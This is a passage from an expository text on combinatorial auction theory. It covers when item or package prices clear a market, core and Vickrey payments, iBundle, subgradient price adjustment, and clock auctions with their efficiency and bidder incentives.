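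For this case, Jagadeesan and Teytelboym also require unit consistency, which means that each bidder regards copies of the same item as substitutes, though a copy may be a complement to other items. This rules out bidders who need a minimum quantity, such as an airline that needs at least four slots to open a base. Unit consistency corresponds to the standard assumption for divisible goods that returns to scale don't increase. Unit and bundle consistency together guarantee clearing prices, and both are essentially necessary in the sense above.

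### Which classes contain which

Unit-demand valuations and valuations that add up item values both satisfy gross substitutes. All gross substitutes valuations are submodular, but some submodular valuations, such as the one with the cap of 2, do not satisfy gross substitutes. Sun and Yang's condition includes gross substitutes as a special case. Items in a row are a separate case because demand can jump by several items at once, while gross substitutes allows swaps.

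All of these conditions except submodularity, which does not guarantee clearing prices, fall under unit and bundle consistency. The ring of four items with a bidder who wants them all also falls under it. The tree result does not, because it depends on the supply as well as the valuations. Bundle consistency guarantees clearing prices for any supply, but the star example above no longer has them when the seller adds a second hub.

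Bundle consistency covers more than one class of valuations, and it guarantees clearing prices only if all the bidders in a market belong to the same class. Bidder 1 in F1 belongs to a class in which everyone sees A and B as complements, and bidder 2 belongs to gross substitutes. Either class alone guarantees clearing prices, but a market that mixes them may have none.

An auctioneer can sometimes help ensure that linear clearing prices exist by defining lots that bidders regard as substitutes. Jagadeesan and Teytelboym mention power markets and certain spectrum auctions as examples.

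## Package prices: how existence is restored and what it costs

When no item prices clear a market, the auctioneer can price whole packages instead. If each bidder may face its own price list, clearing prices exist for any valuations. In the simplest example, from Parkes's *Iterative Combinatorial Auctions* (2006), the auctioneer charges each bidder its own value for each package. Every bidder then gets zero utility from every package, including the empty one, and so is willing to accept any of them. The seller's revenue from any allocation equals that allocation's total value, so the seller maximizes revenue by choosing an efficient allocation.

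These prices show that clearing prices exist, but an auctioneer would need to know every bidder's value for every package to set them. Bikhchandani and Ostroy's linear programs are more informative because they show whether a given market can clear with item prices, needs package prices, or needs package prices that differ across bidders.

### Three programs for one allocation problem

The configuration LP limits the use of each item separately, so bidders can combine fractions of packages that no real division of the items could provide. Bikhchandani and Ostroy add variables that tie the fractions to complete divisions of the supply. Suppose there is one copy of each item. The programs below keep the fractions $z_i(x)$, the objective and the rule that each bidder's fractions add up to one, but change the supply constraints.

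The partition program has a weight $y(k)$ for each partition $k$, meaning a way of splitting the items into packages without deciding who gets them. Two items have two partitions, {AB} and {A, B}. The weights add up to one, and bidders can use a package only as far as the chosen partitions contain it:

$$\sum_i z_i(x) \le \sum_{k \ni x} y(k) \quad \text{for each non-empty package } x .$$

There is one such constraint per package, so the dual has one price per package, the same for all bidders.

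The allocation program has a weight $y(a)$ for each full allocation $a$, which also determines who gets each package. The weights again add up to one, and

$$z_i(x) \le \sum_{a \,:\, a_i = x} y(a) \quad \text{for each bidder } i \text{ and non-empty package } x .$$

This gives one constraint for each bidder and package, so the dual prices are personalised package prices.

The allocation program's optimal value is $V^*$, even when fractional solutions are allowed. Any feasible solution defines a lottery over allocations, in which $a$ is drawn with probability $y(a)$. Bidder $i$ receives package $x$ with probability at least $z_i(x)$, so the lottery's average value is at least the value of the feasible solution. Every draw is an actual allocation, worth at most $V^*$, so the feasible solution is also worth at most $V^*$. Bikhchandani and colleagues give this argument, and Parkes and Ungar remark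 that the program works "essentially by formulating away the problem". With 20 items and 10 bidders, the program needs at least $10^{20}$ new variables.

In each case, the dual minimises the clearing objective $W$ over the corresponding kind of price. Prices clear when $W$ equals $V^*$, and the minimum over personalised package prices is always $V^*$, so personalised clearing prices always exist. Linear prices are a special case of common package prices, which are a special case of personalised ones, so each more general kind of price can lower the minimum of $W$ but never raise it. The table shows the minimum for the two markets that have no linear clearing prices.

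| Program | Prices in its dual | Market F1 ($V^* = 3$) | Market F2 ($V^* = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration LP | linear | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Partition program | common package | 3.5 | 1 |
| Allocation program | personalised package | 3 | 1 |

### Package prices for market F1

In F1, bidder 1 values the pair AB at 3 and either item alone at 0, while bidder 2 values either item, or both together, at 2, so the efficient allocation gives bidder 1 the pair.

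Common package prices cannot support this allocation. As with item prices, A and B must each cost at least 2 and the pair at most 3. Such prices can satisfy both bidders, but the seller could collect at least 4 by selling A and B separately, so selling the pair does not maximise its revenue.

Personalised prices solve the problem. Suppose bidder 1 faces a price of 2 for the pair and 0 for a single item, while bidder 2 faces a price of 2 for any package. Bidder 1 then wants the pair, and bidder 2 is content to buy nothing. The seller earns 2 from the pair and cannot earn more by splitting it between the bidders, because bidder 1 would get one item for free.

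Bidder 1's price for the pair, $q$, can be anything from 2 to 3. Bidder 1's price for a single item can be at most $q - 2$, and so at most 1. Bidder 2's price for the same item must be at least 2. The two bidders must therefore face different prices for both A and B.

The partition program misses this because it doesn't track who receives each part. It can put half its weight on {AB} for bidder 1 and half on {A, B}, with both parts going to bidder 2. It then counts A and B as two packages worth 2 each, although bidder 2 values them at only 2 together. The allocation program prevents this double counting because each allocation gives bidder 2 a single package.

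In F2, where three bidders want AB, BC and AC respectively and each values their pair at 1, a common price list is enough to clear the market. Each pair costs 1, all three items together cost 1, and single items cost 0. The seller cannot sell two pairs at once, so it cannot earn more than 1, and the losing bidders would gain nothing by buying.

### When one price list is enough for everyone

Common package prices always exist if every bidder's valuation is superadditive, meaning that two packages with no item in common are worth at least as much together as separately. A modified version of the lottery argument shows why. The lottery draws a partition according to the weights $y(k)$, then gives each part $x$ to bidder $i$ with probability proportional to $z_i(x)$, leaving it unsold as often as the program does. A bidder may win several parts, but by superadditivity they are worth at least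 the sum of their separate values. The lottery is therefore worth at least as much on average as the fractional solution, so the partition program's optimum is $V^*$.

Parkes lists several kinds of bidder for whom a common price list suffices, including single-minded bidders and bidders for whom any two valuable packages overlap. An example of the second kind is a mobile operator that needs the licence for lower Manhattan and wants as many neighbouring ones as it can get. Such valuations are superadditive because two packages without a common item can't both be valuable.

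*Fair Package Assignment* (Lahaie and Parkes, 2012) proves that superadditive valuations are a maximal domain for common clearing prices, so the guarantee can't extend to any larger class. F1 suggests why. Suppose a bidder values two disjoint packages $X$ and $Y$ at more in total than their union. Suppose also that a rival wants exactly the union, at a value between those two amounts, and that another bidder will outbid everyone for the remaining items. The rival should then win the union. But the first bidder is content to win nothing only if $X$ and $Y$ are each priced at no less than their value to it. Those prices add up to more than the rival would pay for the union, so the seller would prefer to sell $X$ and $Y$ separately.

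Some markets outside this class still have common clearing prices. Gross substitutes markets do, because they have linear clearing prices, which are a special case of common package prices. Submodular valuations do not guarantee common clearing prices. *Dynamic Auction Design Lecture 2* (2025) reproduces a market from Beviá, Quinzii and Silva (1999) in which every bidder has a submodular valuation but no common package prices clear the market. The lecture also shows that the market's efficient allocation is unique.

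| | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 13 | 11 | 9 | 14 |
| Bidder 2 | 8 | 5 | 10 | 13 | 14 | 13 | 15 |
| Bidder 3 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 9 | 9 | 10 |

The efficient allocation gives B to bidder 1, A to bidder 2 and C to bidder 3, for a total of 24. Suppose common package prices supported it.

- Bidder 2 prefers A to AB, so AB costs at least 5 more than A. The seller prefers to sell A and B separately, so AB costs no more than A and B together. B must therefore cost at least 5.
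- Bidder 1 prefers B to A, so A costs at least 2 more than B, which makes at least 7.
- Bidder 2 prefers A to C, so C costs at least 2 more than A, which makes at least 9.

Bidder 3 values C at only 8 and would not buy it. This market needs personalised prices even though nobody in it sees complements.

### Why papers seem to disagree about existence

Brero and Lahaie cite Bikhchandani and Ostroy's 2002 result for the claim that clearing prices exist, by which they mean package prices. Lahaie and Lubin, in *Adaptive Pricing in Combinatorial Auctions*, cite the same result when they note that the complex valuations for which combinatorial auctions are appropriate do not admit linear clearing prices, meaning prices on individual items. Both claims are correct because they concern different kinds of prices.

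Brero and Lahaie's claim also depends on their assumptions about bidders. Their package prices are unrestricted but the same for every bidder, and F1 shows that such prices can still fail. The claim holds in their paper because they assume single-minded bidders and extend their results only to superadditive valuations. Outside that setting, it would need personalised prices. Their auction uses item prices, which may not clear even a market of single-minded bidders, as F2 shows.

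The term "competitive equilibrium" is also ambiguous. *Package Auctions and Exchanges* (Milgrom 2007) states that competitive equilibria typically fail to exist when some goods are not substitutes, but that the core is non-empty. This can be true only if the term refers to equilibria with item prices, because package prices support every core outcome of an auction.

### Core outcomes and clearing prices

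The core consists of the outcomes that no group can improve on by trading among itself. In an auction, a group can trade only if it includes the seller. Let $w(L)$ be the highest total value that the seller and a set $L$ of bidders can create, so that $w(I) = V^*$ for the set $I$ of all bidders. An outcome gives bidder $i$ a payoff $u_i$ and the seller a payoff $r$, none of them negative and all adding up to $V^*$. It is in the core if

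$$r + \sum_{i \in L} u_i \ge w(L) \quad \text{for every set } L \text{ of bidders.}$$

Bikhchandani and Ostroy showed that the core payoffs are exactly the payoffs at personalised clearing prices. It is easy to show that payoffs at clearing prices are in the core. Each bidder already gets the highest utility available at those prices, and the seller gets the highest revenue. At the same prices, the value of any allocation among the seller and the bidders in $L$ is the sum of the bidders' utilities and the seller's revenue, none of which can be higher than what they already get. So $w(L)$ can't exceed the sum of their payoffs.

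For the other direction, start with a core outcome and set

$$p_i(x) = \max\{0,\; v_i(x) - u_i\} .$$

No package then gives bidder $i$ more than $u_i$. If some allocation brought the seller more than $r$, the seller and the bidders paying positive prices in it could together create more value than the sum of their core payoffs, which the core rules out. An efficient allocation gives everyone exactly their core payoff, so the prices clear the market.

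In F1, the seller could sell to bidder 2 for up to 2, so the seller and bidder 2 must get at least 2 between them. Bidder 2 gets nothing in the core, because bidder 1 and the seller can create the full value of 3 without bidder 2. The seller therefore gets between 2 and 3, which matches the price range given above for the pair.

Lahaie and Parkes show that package prices common to all bidders can support every core outcome when valuations are superadditive. With several sellers, prices in Bikhchandani and Ostroy's model can also depend on the seller, as *Pricing in Resource Allocation Games Based on Lagrangean Duality and Convexification* (2019) explains. However, *Core and pricing equilibria in combinatorial exchanges* (2017) reports that the model's equilibria do not always include every core outcome, and gives a different linear program whose equilibria do whenever the core is non-empty.

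### Vickrey payments

A Vickrey auction charges each bidder the value the others lose because it takes part. The bidder's payoff is its marginal product, $V^* - w(I \setminus i)$, the amount by which its participation raises the total value. Under this rule, no bidder can gain by misreporting its values. In F1, bidder 2 would have received an item worth 2 if bidder 1 had stayed out, so bidder 1 pays 2 for the pair and has a payoff of 1. This is the lowest price for the pair at which the market clears.

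Even when linear clearing prices exist, they often can't produce Vickrey payments. Suppose bidder 1 values either item alone at 6 and the pair AB at 11, while bidder 2 wants only one item and values either at 4. Both valuations satisfy gross substitutes, and bidder 1 should win both items. Bidder 1's Vickrey payment is 4. At linear clearing prices, each item must cost at least 4 to keep bidder 2 out, so bidder 1 pays at least 8. With personalised prices, bidder 1 can face a price of 4 for the pair and nothing for a single item, while bidder 2 faces a price of 4 for any package, and the market still clears. In the assignment model, however, the lowest linear clearing prices are the Vickrey payments.

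Even personalised prices cannot always support an outcome in which each bidder receives its marginal product. Suppose bidder 1 wants only A, bidder 2 wants only B, and bidder 3 wants only the pair, and each values what it wants at 3. Bidders 1 and 2 should win, for a total value of 6. Removing either one reduces the best total to 3, so each has a marginal product of 3 and pays nothing. The seller earns zero, although bidder 3 would have paid up to 3 for the same items. This outcome is therefore outside the core, and no clearing prices support it.

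Bikhchandani and Ostroy's 2002 condition identifies when this happens. Clearing prices that give every bidder its Vickrey payoff exist if and only if, for every group $K$ of bidders,

$$V^* - w(I \setminus K) \;\ge\; \sum_{i \in K} \big[ V^* - w(I \setminus i) \big] .$$

The "buyers are substitutes" condition requires a group of buyers to contribute at least as much as the sum of its members' separate marginal products. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare this to workers who do better in a union than by bargaining separately with management.

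If every bidder receives its marginal product and the seller receives the rest of $V^*$, the core inequality for the bidders outside $K$ is the condition above with its terms rearranged. In the three-bidder example, bidders 1 and 2 together contribute $6 - 3 = 3$, but their marginal products add up to 6.

More competition can restore the condition. If one extra bidder wants A at 2 and another wants B at 2, the winners' Vickrey payments rise from 0 to 2 each, and clearing prices can support them. In a similar example from Parkes, the winners pay 0 and 20 without two such competitors and 25 each with them.

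Buyers are substitutes whenever their valuations satisfy gross substitutes, which Bikhchandani and Ostroy describe as almost necessary for this condition. Parkes notes that experiments suggest the condition often fails in realistic settings. An auction can still charge Vickrey payments in those cases if it finds prices that clear the market both with all bidders present and with any one of them removed. It then discounts each bidder's price by the amount the seller's best revenue falls when that bidder is removed. In the three-bidder example, if prices equal values, bidder 1's price is 3 and removing bidder 1 lowers the seller's best revenue from 6 to 3, so the discount is 3 and bidder 1 pays nothing.

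### What package prices cost

The most obvious drawback of package prices is their number, which doubles with every additional item. Some markets cannot be cleared with a shorter list. Lahaie and Lubin describe a construction by Noam Nisan and Ilya Segal with two bidders. Bidder 1 can have any valuation $v_1$, and bidder 2 values each package at the amount bidder 1 would lose by giving it up from the full supply. Every way of dividing all the items between them is then efficient. Clearing prices support every efficient allocation, so at those prices each bidder must be indifferent between all packages, including the empty one. The only clearing prices are therefore the bidders' values.

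F1 becomes such a market if bidder 2 values an item at 3 instead of 2. In larger examples, an auctioneer who finds the clearing prices has learned all the bidders' values. The auctioneer cannot avoid this by not posting prices. Parkes cites a theorem that an auction can find an efficient allocation only if it also gathers enough information to determine clearing prices, at least implicitly.

Personalised prices can also make resale profitable. In F1, bidder 1 can buy A for at most 1, while bidder 2 would pay up to 2 for it. If bidder 1 could resell, it would do at least as well by buying A and selling it to bidder 2 as by buying the pair for itself. So the prices support the efficient allocation only if the seller can prevent such trades. Some bidders may also object to paying more than a rival for the same package. Lahaie and Parkes show that when valuations are superadditive, every core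 outcome is envy-free, meaning that no bidder would rather have another's package at the other's payment. For general valuations, an outcome that is both efficient and envy-free may not exist.

### iBundle

Parkes and Ungar's iBundle, which they presented in 2000, avoids writing out the full price lists. All package prices start at zero, and the auction then repeats these steps:

1. Each bidder bids on every package that comes within a small amount $\varepsilon$ of its best utility, on the understanding that it will win at most one of them.
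2. The auctioneer provisionally accepts the combination of bids that brings the highest revenue.
3. Each losing bidder's prices rise by $\varepsilon$ on the packages it bid for.

The auction ends when every bidder still bidding wins a package. The auctioneer has to state prices only for packages that have received losing bids, since free disposal determines the other prices.

In F1, bidder 1 bids for the pair, and bidder 2 bids for A, for B and for the pair. The loser of each round faces higher prices in the next, so both bidders' prices rise until they pass 2 and bidder 2 drops out. Bidder 1 wins the pair for about 2, its Vickrey payment.

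If bidders follow these rules honestly, the final allocation is within $3\min(n, m)\,\varepsilon$ of the efficient value. With 20 items, 10 bidders and $\varepsilon = 1$, the loss is at most 30. iBundle also has a version with common prices, but that version's guarantee requires that any two packages a losing bidder bids for in the same round share an item. Bidder 2 in F1 violates this condition by bidding for A and B separately.

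*Ascending Auctions with Package Bidding* (Ausubel and Milgrom, 2002) reaches the same outcomes through proxies that bid for the bidders. The outcome is in the core for the preferences that bidders report, and it matches the Vickrey outcome when goods are substitutes.

Lahaie and Lubin tested the personalised version of iBundle in simulated auctions with 30 items. When each bidder wanted one package from a limited list, iBundle cleared all 300 auctions, in about 57 rounds on average. It ended with about 150 package prices, a small fraction of the billion or so possible packages. But it cleared none of the 100 auctions in which items had individual values and pairs of items could add extra value. Bidders in those auctions were interested in far too many packages, and iBundle had accumulated more than 2,600 price terms on average when it reached the three-hour limit. The same problem arises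 even when a package is worth just the sum of its items' values, where 30 item prices would be enough.

People face a similar burden. Lahaie and Lubin cite laboratory experiments with up to 18 items in which iBundle was about as efficient as auctions with linear prices but took many more rounds.

Their own auction starts with item prices and adds a surcharge or discount for a particular package only when the current prices seem unable to clear the market. It cleared the market in at least 97% of simulations of every type, usually with 10 to 20 such adjustments on top of the 30 item prices. But to keep the calculations manageable, it checks the seller's revenue only over packages that bidders have already bid for, which is weaker than the full clearing condition.

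In their worked example, three bidders each value a different pair of items (AB, BC or AC) at 3, and a fourth values ABC at 4. The auction stops with each item priced at 1.51 and a discount of 1.12 on ABC, so ABC costs 3.41. These prices fail the full condition because the seller would earn more, 4.53, by selling AB and C separately. Prices of 0 for single items, 3 for each pair and 4 for ABC meet it.

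## Reaching the prices by asking bidders what they demand

An auctioneer can minimise the clearing objective $W$ without knowing any bidder's values. Each round, it posts item prices and asks every bidder for a favourite package. It then raises the price of any item with more requests than copies and lowers the price of any item with fewer. The bidders' answers give the slope of $W$ at the posted prices, so adjusting prices by supply and demand in this way is a standard method for minimising a convex function.

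### Excess supply as a subgradient

$W$ is convex and piecewise linear in the prices, so with a single item its graph consists of connected line segments. Along each segment, the bidders' preferred choices stay the same, and the slope is supply minus total demand. At a kink, some bidder is indifferent between choices, and the slope changes there.

A subgradient extends the idea of a slope to kinks and to several prices. A vector $g$ is a subgradient of $W$ at $p$ if

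$$W(q, v) \ge W(p, v) + g \cdot (q - p) \quad \text{for all prices } q .$$

Suppose bidder $i$ answers $x_i$ at prices $p$. At any other prices $q$ it could still choose $x_i$, so

$$U(q, v_i) \ge v_i(x_i) - q \cdot x_i = U(p, v_i) - (q - p) \cdot x_i .$$

Adding this up over the bidders, and adding the price of the supply, $q \cdot c = p \cdot c + (q - p) \cdot c$, gives

$$W(q, v) \ge W(p, v) + \Big( c - \sum_i x_i \Big) \cdot (q - p) .$$

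So supply minus total demand is a subgradient, even if a bidder has several equally good favourite packages and names any one of them. Abernethy, Lahaie and Telgarsky (2015), in *Rate of Price Discovery in Iterative Combinatorial Auctions*, prove the same result for package prices, where the seller's revenue-maximising allocation replaces the supply.

To reduce $W$, the auctioneer moves prices in the opposite direction. Write $d = \sum_i x_i - c$ for excess demand and $\eta$ for the step size. The new prices are $p + \eta d$, with any negative price replaced by zero.

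A step in this direction does not always lower $W$, but it does bring prices closer to the minimisers when $W$ is high enough. For any minimiser $p^*$, the inequality above gives $d \cdot (p^* - p) \ge W(p, v) - W(p^*, v)$. Expanding the squared distance from the new prices $p'$ to $p^*$ then gives

$$\|p' - p^*\|^2 \le \|p - p^*\|^2 - 2\eta \big[ W(p, v) - W(p^*, v) \big] + \eta^2 \|d\|^2 .$$

The distance shrinks whenever $W$ exceeds its minimum by more than $\eta \|d\|^2 / 2$.

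### A run in market S

In market S, bidder 1 values A at 6, B at 4 and the pair at 8. Bidder 2 values A at 5, B at 5 and the pair at 9. We start from prices (3, 1) with a step of 1.

| Prices (A, B) | Bidder 1 asks for | Bidder 2 asks for | Excess demand | $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | AB | AB | (1, 1) | 13 |
| (4, 2) | AB (tied) | AB (tied) | (1, 1) | 11 |
| (5, 3) | B (tied) | B | (−1, 1) | 11 |
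| (4, 4) | A | A (tied) | (1, −1) | 11 |

One step takes the prices to (4, 2), where $W$ reaches its minimum of 11. These prices clear the market, but the auctioneer sees two requests for each item and continues adjusting them. With ties broken in the least helpful way, as in the table, the prices return to (5, 3) after (4, 4) and repeat the cycle. Every price list in this cycle clears the market, but the auctioneer can never tell from the bidders' answers. If both bidders instead asked for B alone at (4, 2), the next prices would be (3, 3), and $W$ would rise to 12 for a round.

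Averaging the prices (5, 3) and (4, 4) solves the problem here. At the average, (4.5, 3.5), bidder 1's only favourite is A and bidder 2's only favourite is B.

### A run in market F1

Market F1 has no linear clearing prices. Bidder 1 values the pair at 3 and either item alone at 0, and bidder 2 wants one item and values either at 2. We start from prices (1.4, 1.5) with a step of 0.2.

| Prices (A, B) | Bidder 1 asks for | Bidder 2 asks for | Excess demand | $W$ |
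|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.4, 1.5) | AB | A | (1, 0) | 3.6 |
| (1.6, 1.5) | nothing | B | (−1, 0) | 3.6 |

The next prices are (1.4, 1.5) again. Demand alternates between three items and one, while the supply is two. No bidder has a tie at either price list, so better tie-breaking wouldn't help. The average prices, (1.5, 1.5), do minimise $W$, at 3.5.

But the answers average to the optimal fractional allocation from the configuration LP, which is worth 3.5. Bidder 1 asks for the pair half of the time, and bidder 2 asks for A half of the time and B the other half.

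The same happens in other markets if the steps are small and the auction is long. As long as no price hits zero, the total price change over $K$ rounds is $\eta$ times the sum of the excess demands. Prices stay within a bounded range, so average excess demand must shrink towards zero as $K$ grows. If a price does hit zero, the item may be in excess supply on average, which the LP allows. The shares of rounds in which each bidder asks for each package therefore come to satisfy the LP's supply constraints, and their value approaches the LP optimum as the steps get smaller. If linear prices can't clear the market, the auctioneer ends up with an approximate solution to the fractional problem and can't carry out that solution.

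### How many rounds it takes

Adding up the distance inequality over $K$ rounds with a fixed step bounds the average amount by which $W$ exceeds its minimum:

$$\frac{\|p_1 - p^*\|^2}{2 \eta K} + \frac{\eta G^2}{2},$$

where $p_1$ is the starting price list and $G$ is the largest length of the excess demand vector. Since $W$ is convex, its value at the average prices satisfies the same bound. Large steps make up the initial distance quickly but leave a bigger error at the end. In F1, with $\eta = 0.2$ and $G = 1$, that remaining error is at most 0.1, which is exactly how far the prices in the loop stay above the minimum. If the auctioneer knows $K$ in advance and sets the step in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, the whole bound shrinks at that rate, so halving the error takes about four times as many rounds.

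Abernethy and colleagues use steps that shrink over time, equal to $V/\sqrt{t}$ in round $t$, where $V$ is an upper limit on any bidder's value for a package. After $T$ rounds, $W$ at a weighted average of the prices exceeds its minimum by at most the order of

$$\frac{\kappa^2 V \ln T}{\sqrt{T}} .$$

The factor $\kappa$ depends on the number of bidders and the kind of price. With 20 items and 10 bidders, the paper's formulas limit $\kappa^2$ to about 78,000 for item prices and about 508 million for common package prices. This is a formal reason to expect package-price auctions to be slow, but not a proof, because both figures are upper limits and the paper leaves lower limits to future work. The bound is also far too loose for planning an auction. Even if its unspecified constant were 1, guaranteeing an error below $V$ with item prices would take about five trillion rounds.

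The result allows for mistakes by the bidders. In one version, each bidder's values fluctuate randomly from round to round, and the bidder picks the best package for that round's values. The bound then holds with high probability for the average of $W$ over the fluctuations. The fluctuations may be correlated across bidders, but their distribution must be the same in every round, which rules out bidders who revise their values after seeing how rivals bid.

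Convergence here means that $W$ approaches its minimum in the limit. The prices need not converge, since $W$ may reach its minimum throughout a region, like the pentagon of clearing prices in market S. Abernethy and colleagues show that adding a small penalty on high prices makes the target unique and ensures that the prices converge to it, but leaves some mismatch between supply and demand.

### Reaching exact clearing prices under substitutes

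When all bidders have gross substitutes valuations in whole numbers, an auctioneer can reach exact clearing prices in finitely many rounds. Ausubel does this in *An Efficient Dynamic Auction for Heterogeneous Commodities* with the same function $W$, but has the auctioneer ask each bidder for all of its favourite packages instead of one.

An example from that paper shows the problem with getting only one answer from each bidder. Three bidders each want one of two items and don't mind which. While both prices are equal and low, at least one item has too many requests. If the auctioneer raises its price slightly, all three bidders switch to the other item. The auctioneer then has to raise that item's price, and the bidders can keep switching back and forth for as long as the auction lasts. The auctioneer should raise both prices together, but can't tell this from one answer per bidder.

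With complete lists of favourites, the auctioneer can work out $W$ at every price list reached by adding 0 or 1 to each price. The auctioneer then moves to the list with the lowest $W$, breaking ties by choosing the lowest prices. Under gross substitutes, this choice is always unique. In market S, starting from zero, the prices go through (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 2) to (4, 2), while $W$ falls from 17 to 15, 13, 12 and 11. No further increase lowers $W$, so the auction stops at the lowest clearing prices.

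Prices in this auction start at zero and only rise. Ausubel also gives a version that alternates between rising and falling phases and reaches clearing prices from any whole-number starting prices.

### The combinatorial clock auction

Most governments that sell spectrum with item prices use a simpler rule. In the clock phase of a combinatorial clock auction, the auctioneer raises the price of every over-demanded item by a fixed percentage, often 5%, and never lowers a price. The phase ends when no item is over-demanded. Bidders can then bid for further packages or raise their earlier bids in a supplementary round. The auctioneer chooses the best feasible combination of bids from both phases, treating each package a bidder demanded in the clock phase as a bid at the prices then in force. This two-phase format comes from the clock-proxy design of Ausubel and colleagues.

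The price rises by the same percentage whether requests for an item exceed supply by one or by ten. At 5% a round, a price takes 15 rounds to double and 95 rounds to grow a hundredfold. Large spectrum auctions can take more than 100 rounds, according to Soumalias and colleagues, and each round may require costly business modelling by the bidders. Some auctioneers therefore raise prices by as much as 10% a round, which roughly halves the number of rounds but can lower efficiency.

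Bigger price steps are more likely to overshoot. Suppose two bidders value a single item at 100 and 98. Any price from 98 to 100 clears the market, but a 5% increase from 97 raises the price to 101.85, and neither bidder wants the item at that price. The subgradient rule would then lower the price. A clock auction would not, so the auctioneer is left with two equal bids of 97 from the previous round. If the auctioneer picks the bidder who values the item at 98, the sale loses 2% of the possible value, unless the bidders raise their offers in the supplementary round.

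Searching for prices is also slow when they can only rise. Abernethy and colleagues compare the task to guessing a secret number between 0 and 1 when each guess reveals only whether it was too low. Getting within a thousandth takes about a thousand guesses if they can only go up, but about ten if they can also go down, because each guess can then halve the remaining range.

### When the clock auction is efficient

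*Efficiency with Linear Prices?* analyses a clock auction without a supplementary round and shows that it can be very inefficient even when bidders answer truthfully. One co-author, Ziegler (2012), gives the proofs and simulations at length in *Efficiency and Pricing in Combinatorial Auctions and the Impact of Side Constraints* and calls the central difficulty demand masking. The smallest version has two items and three bidders.

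| | A | B | AB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Bidder 2 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Bidder 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The efficient allocation gives A to bidder 1 and B to bidder 2, for a total value of 14. Both items are over-demanded at first, so their prices rise together by 1 each round. Bidder 2 prefers the pair to B alone until both options are too expensive, so it never asks for B alone. The auction ends with a total value of 10. With $m$ items and suitable bidders, the efficiency of such a market can fall to nearly $2/(m+1)$.

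Linear clearing prices exist in this example, such as (8, 4). The clock does not reach them because it raises the prices of A and B at the same speed, although A has three requests and B has two. B ends up at 6, which is more than bidder 2 would pay for it. The subgradient rule with a step of 1 raises A by 2 and B by 1 each round, so prices move from (0, 0) to (2, 1), (4, 2) and (6, 3). At (6, 3), bidder 2 is indifferent between B and the pair. Depending on its answer, the next prices are (8, 4) or (7, 4), and both clear the market.

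The allocation can be inefficient even if bidders bid on every package that would be profitable at the current prices. Suppose bidder 1 values AB at 4 and BC at 100, and bidder 2 values AB at 2. Suppose also that bidders can't discard unwanted items, so other packages are worth nothing to them. Competition for AB drives up its price, and bidder 1 ends up bidding 4 on AB and only 3 on BC. An auctioneer who picks the highest bids will give bidder 1 AB, which is worth 4 to them, instead of BC, which is worth 100.

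The paper also describes a modified auction, called CC+, that is efficient for any valuations. The auctioneer keeps raising an item's price as long as at least one bidder asks for it, and charges Vickrey payments at the end. Bidding on every profitable package in every round is then an ex post equilibrium, meaning that if the others bid this way, no bidder would regret doing the same after learning their values. CC+ is efficient even when no linear clearing prices exist, because it uses prices only to draw out bids. The final prices don't clear the market, and the winners don't pay them. By the end, bidders have revealed their values for all the packages they want (up to the size of the price step), so the auctioneer could have found the efficient allocation from complete sealed bids instead.

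Ziegler simulated both auctions 50 times for each combination of market and bidding behaviour. The table gives average efficiency as a percentage of $V^*$.

| Market | Auction | Bids on favourites only | Bids on ten best packages | Bids on all profitable packages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport, 25 items, 15 bidders | Clock | 99.5 | 97.0 | 96.8 |
| | CC+ | 99.6 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Land, 9 items, 5 bidders | Clock | 96.5 | 98.0 | 99.0 |
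| | CC+ | 96.5 | 98.2 | 100.0 |
| Land, 15 items, 6 bidders | Clock | 83.0 | 92.1 | 99.3 |
| | CC+ | 83.1 | 91.9 | 99.9 |

At least in the largest land market, efficiency depends much more on how many packages bidders bid for than on which of the two auctions is used. When bidders there bid only on their favourites, one of the clock auctions reached just 61% efficiency. Bidding on every profitable package took about 369,000 bids per auction, while Ziegler cites laboratory experiments in which people submitted about ten to twelve bids a round. The dissertation also simulates a second stage with package bids. In the nine-item market, when bidders had bid only on their favourites in the clock stage, the second stage raised average efficiency from 96.5% to 97.9%, although the simulation generously assumed that they would then bid on every package still profitable at the final clock prices.

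### Why bidders might not answer truthfully

The subgradient rule finds the minimum of $W$ only if each bidder names its true favourite package at the current prices. Brero et al. and Soumalias et al. both assume this behaviour, known as myopic best response or straightforward bidding, and treat incentives as a separate problem.

A large bidder that pays the final item prices has a reason to ask for less than it wants. Suppose the seller has two copies of an item. Bidder 1 values each copy at 10, and bidder 2 wants only one copy, which it values at 6. If both are truthful, the price rises to 6 and bidder 1 buys both copies, for a utility of 8. If bidder 1 asks for only one copy from the start, the auction ends at a price of zero and bidder 1's utility is 10, but the total value falls from 20 to 16. Ausubel notes that this incentive grows with the bidder's market share.

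The combinatorial clock auction weakens this incentive by basing payments on Vickrey's principle, as Ausubel and Baranov explain in *Market Design and the Evolution of the Combinatorial Clock Auction*. But a bidder's payment then depends mainly on its rivals' bids, so some of its own bids can affect only what the rivals pay. In *Are Dynamic Vickrey Auctions Practical?*, Levin and Skrzypacz (2014) find equilibria in which bidders ask for too little or too much, or bid to harm a rival. These equilibria arise even in a simple market for identical goods, so complements are not needed to produce them.

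Bidders may also want to hide their interests until late in the auction. Activity rules discourage this by limiting later bids based on earlier ones. Traditional rules assign points to each item and don't let a bidder ask for items with more total points than before. *Revealed Preference and Activity Rules in Dynamic Auctions* (Ausubel and Baranov, 2020) argues that such rules are both too strong and too weak when items aren't substitutes. They can block honest bids, for instance when a bidder wants to switch to an item with more points because its first choice has become expensive. They also allow parking, in which a bidder keeps its points by asking for items it doesn't want.

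A rule based on revealed preference tests the answers against each other. Suppose a bidder asks for $x$ at prices $p$ and for $x'$ at prices $p'$. If both answers are truthful, then

$$v(x) - p \cdot x \ge v(x') - p \cdot x' \quad \text{and} \quad v(x') - p' \cdot x' \ge v(x) - p' \cdot x .$$

Adding these inequalities removes the values and leaves

$$(p' - p) \cdot (x' - x) \le 0 .$$

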